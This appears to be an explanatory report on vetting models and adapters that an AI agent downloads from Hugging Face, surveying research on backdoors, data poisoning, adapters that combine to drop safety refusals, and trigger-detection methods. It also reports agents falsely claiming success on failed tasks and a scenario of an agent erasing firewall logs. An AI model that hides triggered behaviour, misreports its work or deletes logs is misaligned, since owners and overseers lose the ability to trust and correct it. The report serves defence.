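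*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark's scan included 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the Hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", the type that the five malicious models imitated. The table applies the same hypothetical scanner to each group.

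| Where the agent looks | Chance that a random pick is one of the five | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Hub | 1 in 655,000 | 3,273 | 0.15% |
| Repositories with GGUF files | 1 in 45,000 | 226 | 2.2% |
| Models tagged as unrestricted | 1 in 1,300 | 6 or 7 | 43% |

The last row is a rough estimate because it combines a July count with November attacks and assumes that all five carried those tags. Even so, an alert that is almost certainly false for the Hub as a whole could have almost an even chance of being true in the group that attackers chose.

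Attackers also use names and rankings to attract visitors. The publisher of the two models with changing templates had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer discovered used a borrowed name and appeared on the trending list. An agent that accepts models only from the official accounts of a few established publishers probably faces less risk than one that picks models at random. No one seems to have measured the risk per download for agents, so neither 1 in 655,000 nor 1 in 1,300 should be used as an estimate of it.

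False alarms are also less of a problem for an agent than for a registry. Hugging Face would need people to review 3,273 alerts, while the shop's agent can skip a flagged model and try the next one. Skipping is harder in fields such as object detection, where harmless models often trigger alerts.

### How to treat each result

| Result | What it means | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The scanners found nothing they look for in this version | Continue with the other checks and keep the safe loading settings |
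| Flagged | At least one scanner found something risky, which may be harmless | Don't load the file; use another model or ask the owner |
| Not scanned | The scan is waiting, failed or couldn't read the file | Treat the file as unknown; wait, scan it locally or use another model |
| Scanned at an older version | The verdict may apply to different files | Treat as not scanned, unless the file hashes are identical |

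The agent should look at the individual scanners' results as well as the overall label. If no scanner that understands the model's format returned a result, "Safe" means "not scanned". A program can detect this using a fixed list of which scanners must report a completed check for each format.

A person should review any flagged file, because an agent trying to finish its task may rationalize the alert as a false alarm. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* states that Hugging Face marks some non-malicious models as dangerous and fails to mark some malicious ones. The detailed report is more useful than the label, since JFrog's report can show the suspicious code. If the only flagged file is a spare pickle copy of the weights, the agent can skip it but still needs to check the remaining files.

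Old verdicts are easy to mistake for current ones. In Protect AI's record for a small test repository, *mishig / testdocs*, three of the seven listed versions are marked "Never scanned". An agent should request the results for the exact commit it plans to download. If the publisher has changed only the model card since the last scan, the weights will have the same hash and the old verdict on them still applies, but a changed chat template needs a new check.

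A scanner's verdict on an unchanged file can also change. JFrog rescans public models every few hours and keeps adding to its database of malicious ones, and Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains how users can dispute a finding in the public database of Protect AI's results. A file that passed at release may fail a month later because someone has discovered what it does. The shop owner should therefore have even a pinned version rescanned from time to time.

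## Testing weights and adapters for hidden behaviour

A model file that runs no code can still contain a harmful model, because the weights determine what the model outputs. If a publisher trains a review classifier to favour one brand, that bias is stored in the same weights as its ability to classify reviews.

A backdoored model works normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, which makes a backdoor much harder to find than constant misbehaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned in training.

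### Why accuracy tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in a million, and an agent tests the model on 10,000 random inputs. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

A tester would need to run about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, and one wrong label among them would look like an ordinary mistake.

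Many triggers are probably rarer than that. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need two or more triggers in the same input, which makes accidental activation very unlikely. Rarity doesn't protect the owner, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it on purpose, for example by including a particular phrase in a review, which anyone can post.

A trigger can also be a topic or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or fine-tuning the model. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger was a 2026 date in the agent's instructions. It made the model add a tool call that sent data to an outsider, so a tester who used a 2025 date would have missed this.

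### What researchers have trained into open models

Research on hidden triggers in neural networks goes back to at least 2013. In the best-known example in language models, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code if the prompt contained a certain year. Several safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The backdoor simply made the model useless when the trigger appeared, and subtler behaviour may need more data. But an outsider could plausibly get 250 web pages into a developer's training data, so even a well-intentioned publisher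 could release a backdoored model.

An attacker may be able to plant hidden behaviour without poisoning the original training data. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) added triggers by changing a small part of a finished model's weights. Complete records of the original training would not reveal such a change. Some of the altered models produced text in the format of a tool call, but the experiments did not show that a real tool would have run it.

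Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. After ordinary further training, the backdoor still worked in 20% of attempts. When the attacker had prepared it to survive, it worked in 74% of attempts after fine-tuning and 76% after an additional stage of reinforcement learning, and the model did its normal work about as well as before.

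The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) was triggered by the length of the input and made the model reveal its private instructions. It still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

Specialised methods remove hidden behaviour better than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, reports that one such method improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. It trains the model to behave well even when its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, are disturbed. Applying the method takes a specialist, and success on test models does not guarantee that it will work on a particular downloaded model.

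There is little evidence about hidden behaviour in ordinary public releases. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open model, wrote less secure code when prompts contained certain politically sensitive words. A researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as gersonkroiz tried with others to replicate this and could not, but noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of the experiment. Even if the effect is real, it could be an unintended result of training.

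### Why adapters need separate checks

Most adapters use LoRA, which stores a change to a large table of weights as two much smaller tables. In the *Colluding LoRA* (2026) experiments, each adapter had less than 0.5% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Adapters therefore take few resources to make and are quick to publish. They also leave the base model's files unchanged, so the owner can verify the hash of a trusted base and still end up with a harmful combination of base and adapter.

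Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used an adapter to turn a small Qwen model into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as injection attacks. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones made the filter pass every attack that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on the normal test stayed at 95.7%. With 10 poisoned examples, the backdoor did not work. A larger model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer, and 15 were enough for the full effect.

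The adapters did not always learn the trigger Lelle intended. The trigger phrase cited one particular internet standard, but on the Qwen model almost any citation from the same series worked. On a Llama model, one common word from the phrase was enough. Testers are more likely to find such broad triggers by accident, but they can't count on attackers leaving triggers this broad.

People often combine adapters or merge whole models to get several skills at once. According to *Merge Hijacking* (2025), a merged model can inherit a backdoor from a single contributor. *LoRATK* found that an attacker can train one backdoored adapter and merge it into many useful ones without further training. The merged adapters keep both their useful skills and the backdoor.

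Adapters that are harmless separately can also be harmful when combined. *Colluding LoRA* tested a pair, one for writing style and one for mathematics. With either adapter alone, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with none of the harmful requests in one test set. With both loaded, it complied with 91% or 100% of them, depending on which program graded the answers, and the requests needed no trigger. The effect was weaker on a second, harder test set. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes a similar attack on merged models.

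A registry can't test every combination of adapters, since 10,000 adapters form almost 50 million pairs, but an owner only needs to test the combination they plan to use. In the *Colluding LoRA* experiment, a few dozen harmful requests sent to the combined model would have exposed the hidden behaviour. An agent that tests each adapter separately and then loads both would miss it.

No one seems to have published a survey of real adapters on the Hub for hidden behaviour, or documented a case of an adapter with malicious weights. Researchers developed the detectors described below on backdoors they made themselves. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found a malicious adapter repository in May 2026, but it held pickle files that ran code and collected sensitive data when opened. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring at best, because few people have looked and a working backdoor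 leaves no obvious trace.

### Comparing weights with the declared base model

An agent can check where a model came from without running it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool for this and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the Hub have no documented parentage. When a publisher names a base model, the tool can test that claim.

The tool samples weights from the same positions in the new model and in known base models, then measures how similar they are. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derived model stays very close to its parent. On a scale where 1 means identical, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes on a laptop.

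Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose developers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the eight, and it made no false matches in the other 107 pairings. The sample is small, but the similarity scores for related and unrelated models are far apart. The tool reports unclear evidence as inconclusive.

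The tool can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model's weights show no relationship to the original's. A determined attacker can also defeat this kind of comparison, according to the paper. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Stemma* (2026) offer tests that compare outputs instead, which is useful when the weights are not available. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the model to evade its test.

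Confirming a model's parent makes its licence and declared origin more believable, but it is not evidence that the model is safe, since a backdoored version of Mistral is still derived from Mistral. A model with a similarity of 0.998 to its parent can still contain a small malicious edit.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Other tests look for signs of a backdoor in the weights themselves. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics for each adapter, such as how strongly its changes concentrate in one direction. For each of three base models, their detector correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters.

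That result is less useful to the shop owner than it sounds, because the detector first needs about 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. The test adapters also had the same kinds of trigger as the training ones, and the researchers did not test the detector against attackers who knew about it. Lelle had similar success with a different weight statistic on a small Qwen model, but on the 7-billion-parameter version the statistic did little better than guessing.

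*LoRA-Patch* (2026) tests adapters without needing examples of a trigger. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five backdoored adapters disturbed the internal signal linked to refusing requests much more than a clean adapter did. The comparison included only one clean adapter, so it is hard to say how often other clean adapters would look suspicious.

It is sometimes possible to read part of the trigger from the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measured how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even in clean models, so the method compares each token with what is normal for it:

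score = (effect in the suspect − average effect among clean models) / standard deviation among clean models

The token with the highest score, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, is the best candidate for part of the trigger. It was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The user needs the original base model, at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it and a graphics processor. All 14 models had well under a billion parameters.

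Unlike most of these studies, Khilar also tested attackers who knew the method. In 24 models built to defeat it, the method never ranked any part of the trigger first, and the backdoor still worked in 20 of them. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if its publisher has read the paper.

This kind of analysis is harder on larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), written at the end of a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that detecting and removing them is still difficult enough to need further research.

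### Searching for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner for backdoors. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples best. It prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, collects the model's output under 510 different settings, and picks out strings that keep recurring.

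Next, the scanner tests each string for signs of a trigger. When a trigger is present, the model tends to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed reply, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of the same result. As with file scanners, even a much lower false-alarm rate would make most alerts false if backdoored models are very rare.

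The scanner needs a machine that can run the model, and it works only on GPT-style language models, so it may not cover the shop's review classifier. It doesn't need to know the trigger, but its last step recognised the insecure-code backdoor by counting security flaws in the model's answers, so somebody had to decide in advance what kind of harm to measure. The researchers did not test it against attackers who know about the scanner, and they warn that such an attacker could train a model to ignore anything except the exact trigger.

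Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. When the harmful behaviour was already known, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered them for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases related to the trigger in one test model, but none set off the backdoor. An auditor could use such phrases as a lead, but an automatic test that checks only for bad output would have recorded nothing.

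In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. Contestants had the complete weights, and the firm had apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours on the training, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Three people fully solved one of the models and nobody solved the other two, according to the organisers' results reported in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

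The contest also produced convincing false leads. In one, tushard found that certain years and greetings in the instructions repeatedly made a model write an insecure password check, but this was not the backdoor. Large models can be sensitive to small changes in wording even when nobody has tampered with them, so an agent that reports every odd answer as a backdoor will often be wrong.

In a forum post, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the organisers of another contest say that every published scanner they could run on their model missed its backdoor. They have an interest in making the puzzle sound hard, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Jane Street's results.

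### Watching activations while the model runs

A monitor can look for signs of a backdoor each time the model processes an input. Testers don't have to guess the trigger, because the monitor only has to react when somebody uses it. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* review reports that simple probes of activations in controlled models distinguished backdoored from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Some of these probes worked without examples of the trigger.

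*LoRAScan* (2026) applies the idea to adapters. The method monitors about 5% of the places where an adapter connects to the base model and rejects inputs that cause an unusually concentrated spike. An attacker could train an adapter to smooth out these spikes, according to the paper.

Any downloaded model can be monitored, but the monitor has to run for as long as the model is in use. If the monitor scores well on laboratory backdoors, the owner still can't tell from that score how many honest reviews it would reject.

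### Trial runs on the owner's task

The shop owner's most useful test is still a trial on real reviews. If a model labels 45 of 50 correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 79% and 96%. A trial of that size is precise enough to reject a model trained on the wrong language, which is a far more likely problem than a backdoor.

The agent should run the trial with the same adapters, compressed files and chat template that the owner will use, since any of them can change the model's answers.

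An agent can find some hidden preferences in a review classifier by replacing one brand name with another and checking that the label stays the same. It can do the same with product types, languages and dates. Fifty reviews and ten brands make only 500 runs, which a small classifier can finish quickly. The test catches behaviour tied to the details the agent varied, but misses any trigger it didn't try.

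Lelle tested a broader version on adapters. This version places a few dozen unrelated phrases before ordinary inputs and looks for unusual changes in the labels. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters at a threshold chosen to give no false alarms. The same threshold also worked on a larger model and a different model family. But with a second trigger made of ordinary words, one of the test's two measures failed completely unless the phrases closely resembled that trigger.

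The agent can also run two classifiers with different parent models on all ten thousand reviews and compare the labels. A trigger in one model is unlikely to affect the other, and the agent doesn't have to guess the trigger. But ordinary errors will also produce many disagreements. If both models are 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, they will disagree on about 1,800 reviews. The agent can start with the disagreements where both models were confident, but this will not reliably isolate the triggered reviews.

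Asking a chat model whether it has any hidden behaviour gives an agent poor evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. Their most effective auditing tools used other models to write many varied prompts for the model being tested. Audit success depended heavily on how that model had been trained, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

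The table gives the main results for the tests with usable detection and false-alarm figures.

| Test | Found | False alarms | What it needs | Informed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with base models (Bin Adil and Aamir) | 13 of 13 parents | 0 of 107 wrong pairings | A laptop and about two minutes | Not tested |
| Adapter statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 50 of 50 for each of three base models | 0 of 50 for each | About 500 labelled adapters per base model | Not tested |
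| Reading the trigger from weights (Khilar) | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 in a separate test with adjusted scores | The base model, six clean versions and a graphics processor | 0 of 24 found in the two hardest tests |
| Trigger search (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 | A machine that can run the model many times | Not tested |
| Unrelated phrases before inputs (Lelle) | 83% to 87% when no phrase resembled the trigger | None, by choice of threshold | A few dozen phrases and enough computing to run the adapter | Not tested |

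### What an agent can check in minutes

An agent can test a small review classifier in a few minutes on a laptop by comparing its weights with known base models, scoring it on labelled reviews, and rerunning some reviews with the brand names changed. If the model uses an adapter, the agent usually has time to try a few dozen phrases as well. These checks can show that the publisher named the wrong base model, that the classifier doesn't suit the task, or that it has a crude bias.

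Trigger searches take more computing, and their results take more judgement to interpret. They make sense for a language model that many people will use or that will control an agent, but are hardly worth the effort for the shop's classifier.

None of these tests can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the owner has to rely largely on who published it. An established laboratory has a reputation to lose and staff who can investigate a complaint, whereas an anonymous account can disappear. This is a good reason to prefer the laboratory's version of a model to a stranger's adapter with a slightly higher score. Reputation is weaker protection, though, against poisoned documents that the laboratory itself failed to notice.

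A specialist audit, which can combine several methods and follow up weak leads, is worth considering when a hidden behaviour could do serious damage. Even an audit can't provide certainty, though. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, in some types of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical examination of the weights would reveal. The proofs don't cover backdoors added through ordinary training on poisoned data, which may be easier to find. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report which triggers and behaviours the tests covered, so that the owner can compare them with the model's intended use.

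## Running the whole check, limiting damage and deciding who approves

No single check catches every kind of bad model, so an agent has to combine several. The invented example below follows the shop owner's review classifier from the search results to a decision.

### Four candidates for one job

The shop sells garden furniture and has ten thousand Dutch reviews to sort. Before the agent starts, the owner labels 50 reviews by hand and writes down three requirements. A source outside the registry must confirm the publisher, the model must load without the publisher's code, and it must label at least 40 of the 50 reviews correctly. The owner sets the pass mark in advance so that the agent can't lower it later to suit a model it has already downloaded.

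The agent's search produces four candidates:

- The look-alike has 310,000 downloads in the last month. It copies the name and model card of a famous laboratory's classifier, and its publisher has trained a hidden trigger into it.
- The mislabelled model comes from a university group that trained it on English hotel reviews and tagged it as Dutch by mistake.
- The custom-code model comes from a start-up and needs Python files from its repository to load.
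- The institute's model comes from a well-known research institute and has only 2,900 downloads.

| Check | Look-alike | Mislabelled model | Custom-code model | Institute's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's website links to this account | No: reject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loads without the publisher's code | Yes | Yes | No: reject | Yes |
| Scan results for the exact version | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |
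| Weights match the declared base model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct labels on 50 Dutch reviews | 46 | 31: reject | Not run | 44 |
| Labels stay the same when brand names change | Nearly always | Nearly always | Not run | Nearly always |

An agent would normally drop a model at its first failure, but the full results are useful because they show that each rejected model failed only one check. The look-alike had the most downloads and was the most accurate on the reviews, so an agent that relied on those two measures would have chosen it along with its trigger.

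The agent can check the publisher, the file list and the scan results before it downloads any weights. These checks rule out the look-alike and the custom-code model, which leaves two models to download and try.

The start-up's model may be safe, but the owner loses little by rejecting it because another candidate does the same job without custom code. The university's model is not malicious, but it labelled 31 of 50 reviews correctly, so its true accuracy on Dutch reviews is probably between 48% and 74%.

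The institute's model is the best candidate, but several things about it are still unknown. Its true accuracy is probably between 76% and 94%, so it could mislabel about 600 to 2,400 of the ten thousand reviews. None of the tests in the table would have caught a backdoor with a rare trigger. An attacker could have controlled the institute's account on the day of the upload, and the institute's description of the training data is unverified. The owner can reasonably accept these uncertainties for a summary of customer opinion, but not for a system that refuses refunds automatically.

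If all four models had failed, the agent should have stopped and reported that. The owner could then let the agent sort the reviews with the language model it already runs on. This may cost more per review, but it adds no new publisher to trust.

### Containment, in order

A check may have missed something, so the owner should also set up four barriers that limit what the model can reach, before anything opens the model's files.

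The model should first go into a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can read, change and contact. The sandbox should hold the model, the loading software and a copy of the reviews, but no passwords, access keys or other files. This mainly limits the harm from hostile code, since there is very little for it to steal.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when an intruder can reach credentials. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads. Like a sandbox for models, that machine was meant to open strangers' files. According to Hugging Face, the intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

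After the download, the owner's software should cut the sandbox's network connection before loading the model. Hostile code then can't send the reviews to anyone or fetch a second program. The block has to include Hugging Face, because the credential thief of 24 November uploaded what it stole to a repository there. The July intruder also controlled its programs through public services, which a company might well allow.

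Cutting the network connection also stops a library from quietly downloading extra code while it loads a model, as Transformers could until March 2026. If loading fails because there is no connection, the owner has found a dependency that nobody checked.

The program that downloads the model needs a registry token, a kind of password for software, only if the model is private or has restricted access, and a read-only token is enough. Since July 2026, publishers and users have been able to create such a token from a ready-made set of permissions, according to Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026). Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, so that the owner can cancel one without disrupting the others.

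A read-only token helps stop hostile code from spreading. The npm worm of 2025 used stolen logins to publish infected packages, which a read-only token doesn't allow. A thief could still use the token to copy any private repositories it covers, so it should stay with the download program and never enter the sandbox.

The last barrier limits the damage a hostile model can do. The loaded model should have no access to a command line or other tools. A classifier needs to return only "favourable" or "unfavourable", so a simple program can reject any other output before the agent reads it. These limits matter more for language models that write free text, the kind that the harmful chat templates of November 2026 targeted.

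None of these barriers protects against wrong labels, whether the model is unsuited to the task or hostile, because the labels are the one thing the owner wants to take out of the sandbox. The owner can limit the harm by keeping the original reviews, reading a sample of the results and not letting a label trigger a refund or a reply. Deleting the sandbox after each trial also helps, since hostile code in one model could tamper with the test of the next.

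### Who decides

The owner can leave the choice to the agent, enforce fixed rules with a separate program, restrict the agent to a private collection of approved models, or approve each model personally. The delays in the table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Who or what decides | Delay for a new model | Choice lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | Almost none | None | Persuasive text and skipped checks |
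| Fixed rules outside the agent | Seconds to minutes | About 2% of the Hub for a ban on custom code; far more for a list of accepted publishers | Misses whatever the rules leave out |
| An internal mirror of approved models | Hours or days; none for a model already there | Nearly all of the Hub | Upkeep, and models that go out of date |
| Human approval | Minutes to days | Whatever the person rejects | Hasty approval on thin evidence |

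Letting the agent decide is fast, and an agent can weigh details that no rule covers, such as whether hotel reviews resemble furniture reviews. But an agent can also be persuaded to make a bad choice. Agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests often accepted an untrusted package server, and in the experiments on tools and skills, persuasive descriptions shifted agents' choices.

Adding a second agent as a reviewer may help, but probably less than it seems. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well when stakes are high. But agents that read the same model card may make the same mistake. A reviewer from a different company may not be independent either, since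 models from several companies invented the same package names in Churilov's tests. A reviewer that sees only the file list, hashes and test scores would be harder to sway.

Fixed rules give the same answer however persuasively a publisher describes its model. A program can refuse any download that has no pinned version, needs custom code, or comes from a publisher that isn't on the owner's list. The agent must not be able to edit the rules or download models by another route. A publisher list might exclude a good model from a small university group. When a new kind of attack appears, the rules also keep approving models that meet the old conditions, without warning anyone.

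Large customers can have the registry enforce some rules. Hugging Face lets an organisation block chosen content on the Hub for members connecting from the company's network. Administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans can also refuse tokens with broad permissions, according to Hugging Face. A shop owner would have to use a small program to enforce rules instead.

An internal mirror is a private store of models that somebody has already checked. For the shop, it might be a folder with three classifiers. The agent can choose freely among them, and a false model card on the Hub can't affect its choice. The drawback is that somebody has to run the checks and add any new model before the agent can use it. A mirror that updates itself from the Hub without new checks loses most of this protection.

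A person can ask whether the job needs a downloaded model at all, which an agent trying to finish a task may never do. But human approval is only as good as the evidence provided. An owner who sees only a repository name and the sentence "all checks passed" has no basis for a decision. If the agent asks for approval twenty times a day, the owner will soon approve requests without reading them.

The agencies' guidance states firmly that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. It lists outbound network traffic among the actions that may need such approval. Read strictly, this could require a person to approve every model download, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

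For the shop, the most sensible arrangement is to enforce fixed rules on every download and ask the owner only about exceptions and the first use of a new model. Once the owner approves a model, it goes into the mirror, and the agent can use it again without asking. A hospital or bank would have good reason to limit its agents to the mirror. No published study appears to have compared these arrangements for agents that choose models, so this advice is based on how each arrangement fails, not on measured results.

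### Why an agent's report is not evidence

Whichever arrangement the owner chooses, the agent's statement that a check passed shouldn't count as the check. The false reports of success in Hugging Face's June 2026 benchmark are easier to interpret alongside the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent and tool | Tasks completed | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) with `hf` | 94% | 2 of 163 runs (1.2%) |
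| Claude Code with web requests or Python | 84% | 11 of 163 runs (6.7%) |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) with `hf` | 93% | 3 of 163 runs (1.8%) |
| Codex with web requests or Python | 92% | 10 of 163 runs (6.1%) |

The rates are low partly because the agents usually succeeded. An owner who relies on the report also needs to know how often an agent reports a failure when one occurs. Codex without `hf` completed 92% of its tasks, so about 13 of 163 runs failed, and it reported success in 10 of those. Claude Code without `hf` misreported 11 of about 26 failures. With `hf`, both agents misreported roughly a fifth to a quarter of their failures. These figures are rough because the completion rates may not cover the same runs, but they suggest that an agent's report is least reliable when the run has failed.

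The tasks were ordinary registry work, not security checks, so the figures don't give error rates for statements like "the publisher is genuine". Errors in security checks may well be more common, since nothing visibly breaks when an agent skips one and the model card may contain text claiming the checks are already done.

An agent's report can be accurate and still mislead the owner. For example, "The scan found no threats" is true even if no scanner could read the file.

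The solution is to have a separate program produce the evidence. In the shop's case, the agent proposes a repository and an exact version. The program looks up the account on the owner's list, fetches the file list and scan results, downloads the files and calculates their hashes. It then runs the model on the 50 reviews in the sandbox and counts the correct labels. The agent can read and explain the results but can't change them.

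The agencies similarly recommend that, for agents in general, independent monitoring compare an agent's reports with system logs, and that agents be isolated so that they can't write to those logs. In one scenario in their guidance, an agent with broad permissions to install updates is asked to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. An agent with the same permissions on the shop's laptop could erase the record of a failed check.

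The checking program can have faults too, especially if the agent choosing the model also wrote it. A person should review the program, then test it with a few harmless cases that it ought to reject, such as a request without a pinned version, a repository with a Python file and a model that scores 31 out of 50. If it approves any of these, its other approvals can't be relied on.

### What to record, and when to check again

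A good record lets somebody else find the exact files, repeat the checks and see who accepted the remaining risk. The table uses the winning model from the example.

| Field | Entry for the institute's model |
|---|---|
| Name and source | Full repository name, registry and date of download |
| Version | Full commit identifier, with separate entries for any adapter or base model |
| Hashes | SHA-256 value of every downloaded file |
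| Software and settings | Versions of Transformers and PyTorch; custom code off |
| Publisher check | Address of the institute's page that links to the account, and the date |
| Scan results | Each scanner's result and date, including any that couldn't read a file |
| Trial | 44 of 50 correct, the hash of the test file and the result of the brand test |
| Approved use | Sorting Dutch furniture reviews for a summary, with no automatic replies |
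| Approver | The owner's name and the date |
| Next check | A date, and the events that require an earlier check |

The owner should record the approved use, which is easy to leave out. Without it, another agent may find the model in the mirror a year later and use it for something else, such as deciding which complaints deserve a refund. The owner should also record each rejected candidate, since the next agent that runs the same search will probably find the look-alike again.

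Larger organisations may already have a place for this information. Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data and software in a system, and a register of model versions that have passed verification and testing. The agency issued this guidance with partners in seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice, also recommends signing the bill of materials so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

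A new version of the model needs the full set of checks, because the old results apply only to the old files. An update to Transformers or PyTorch needs a shorter set, mainly a repeat of the trial, because it could change how the model loads or what it returns. The owner should also recheck the model after a security incident at the registry or the publisher, or when a scanner changes its verdict on a file. A new use needs a new trial even if no file has changed, because results from the 50 Dutch reviews, for example, wouldn't show how well the model handles German ones.

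A model can also become less suitable even if none of its files change. If the shop starts selling barbecues, customers will write about things the trial never covered. Testing the model on fifty newly labelled reviews every few months would reveal a large drop in accuracy, but not a small one. The Australian guidance recommends periodic testing and warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data. The agent should therefore be able to use the labelled reviews but not change them.

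### How official guidance compares

Most steps in this procedure appear somewhere in official guidance, but that guidance mostly treats models and agents separately and rarely covers agents choosing models.

The Australian Signals Directorate's supply-chain guidance assumes that an organisation selects its models and has time to question a supplier. It recommends safe file formats, hashes, signatures, scanners and tests of each new version. It notes that AI agents may have their own security concerns and refers readers elsewhere for specific advice.

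The Australian Signals Directorate's agent guidance, issued with its partners in May 2026, comes closer. The agencies warn about malicious tools with names similar to legitimate ones, agents that load new packages as they work, and persuasive tool descriptions. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions. But the third-party components they describe are mainly tools and other agents, so readers have to extend the advice to models that an agent picks.

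In its 2025 entry on supply chains, OWASP says that model cards "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model". It warns that a publisher can train a model to pass published tests, and recommends testing the model for its intended use, as the shop owner did. The entry doesn't discuss agents that choose the model.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list of risks for agents, which includes supply-chain attacks on components that an agent loads while it runs. Shah, in a security company's summary titled *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, writes that this category covers model files fetched during a run. It is the closest match to an agent that searches the Hub and loads what it finds. The recommended measures, including pinned versions, curated registries and sandboxes, agree with the procedure in the example.

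OWASP has since linked its list of risks for language models to its list for agents. The 2026 language-model list includes third-party models and adapters in its supply-chain entry, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and maps its risks to those on the agent list (OWASP, 2026). According to Cyber Security News, teams should use both lists once a model has tools and require human approval for sensitive actions that they can't undo. Loading a hostile file is hard to undo if it has already sent out a password, but a download into an empty sandbox is easy to delete. The same model may therefore need a person's approval on a laptop that holds credentials but not in a sandbox.

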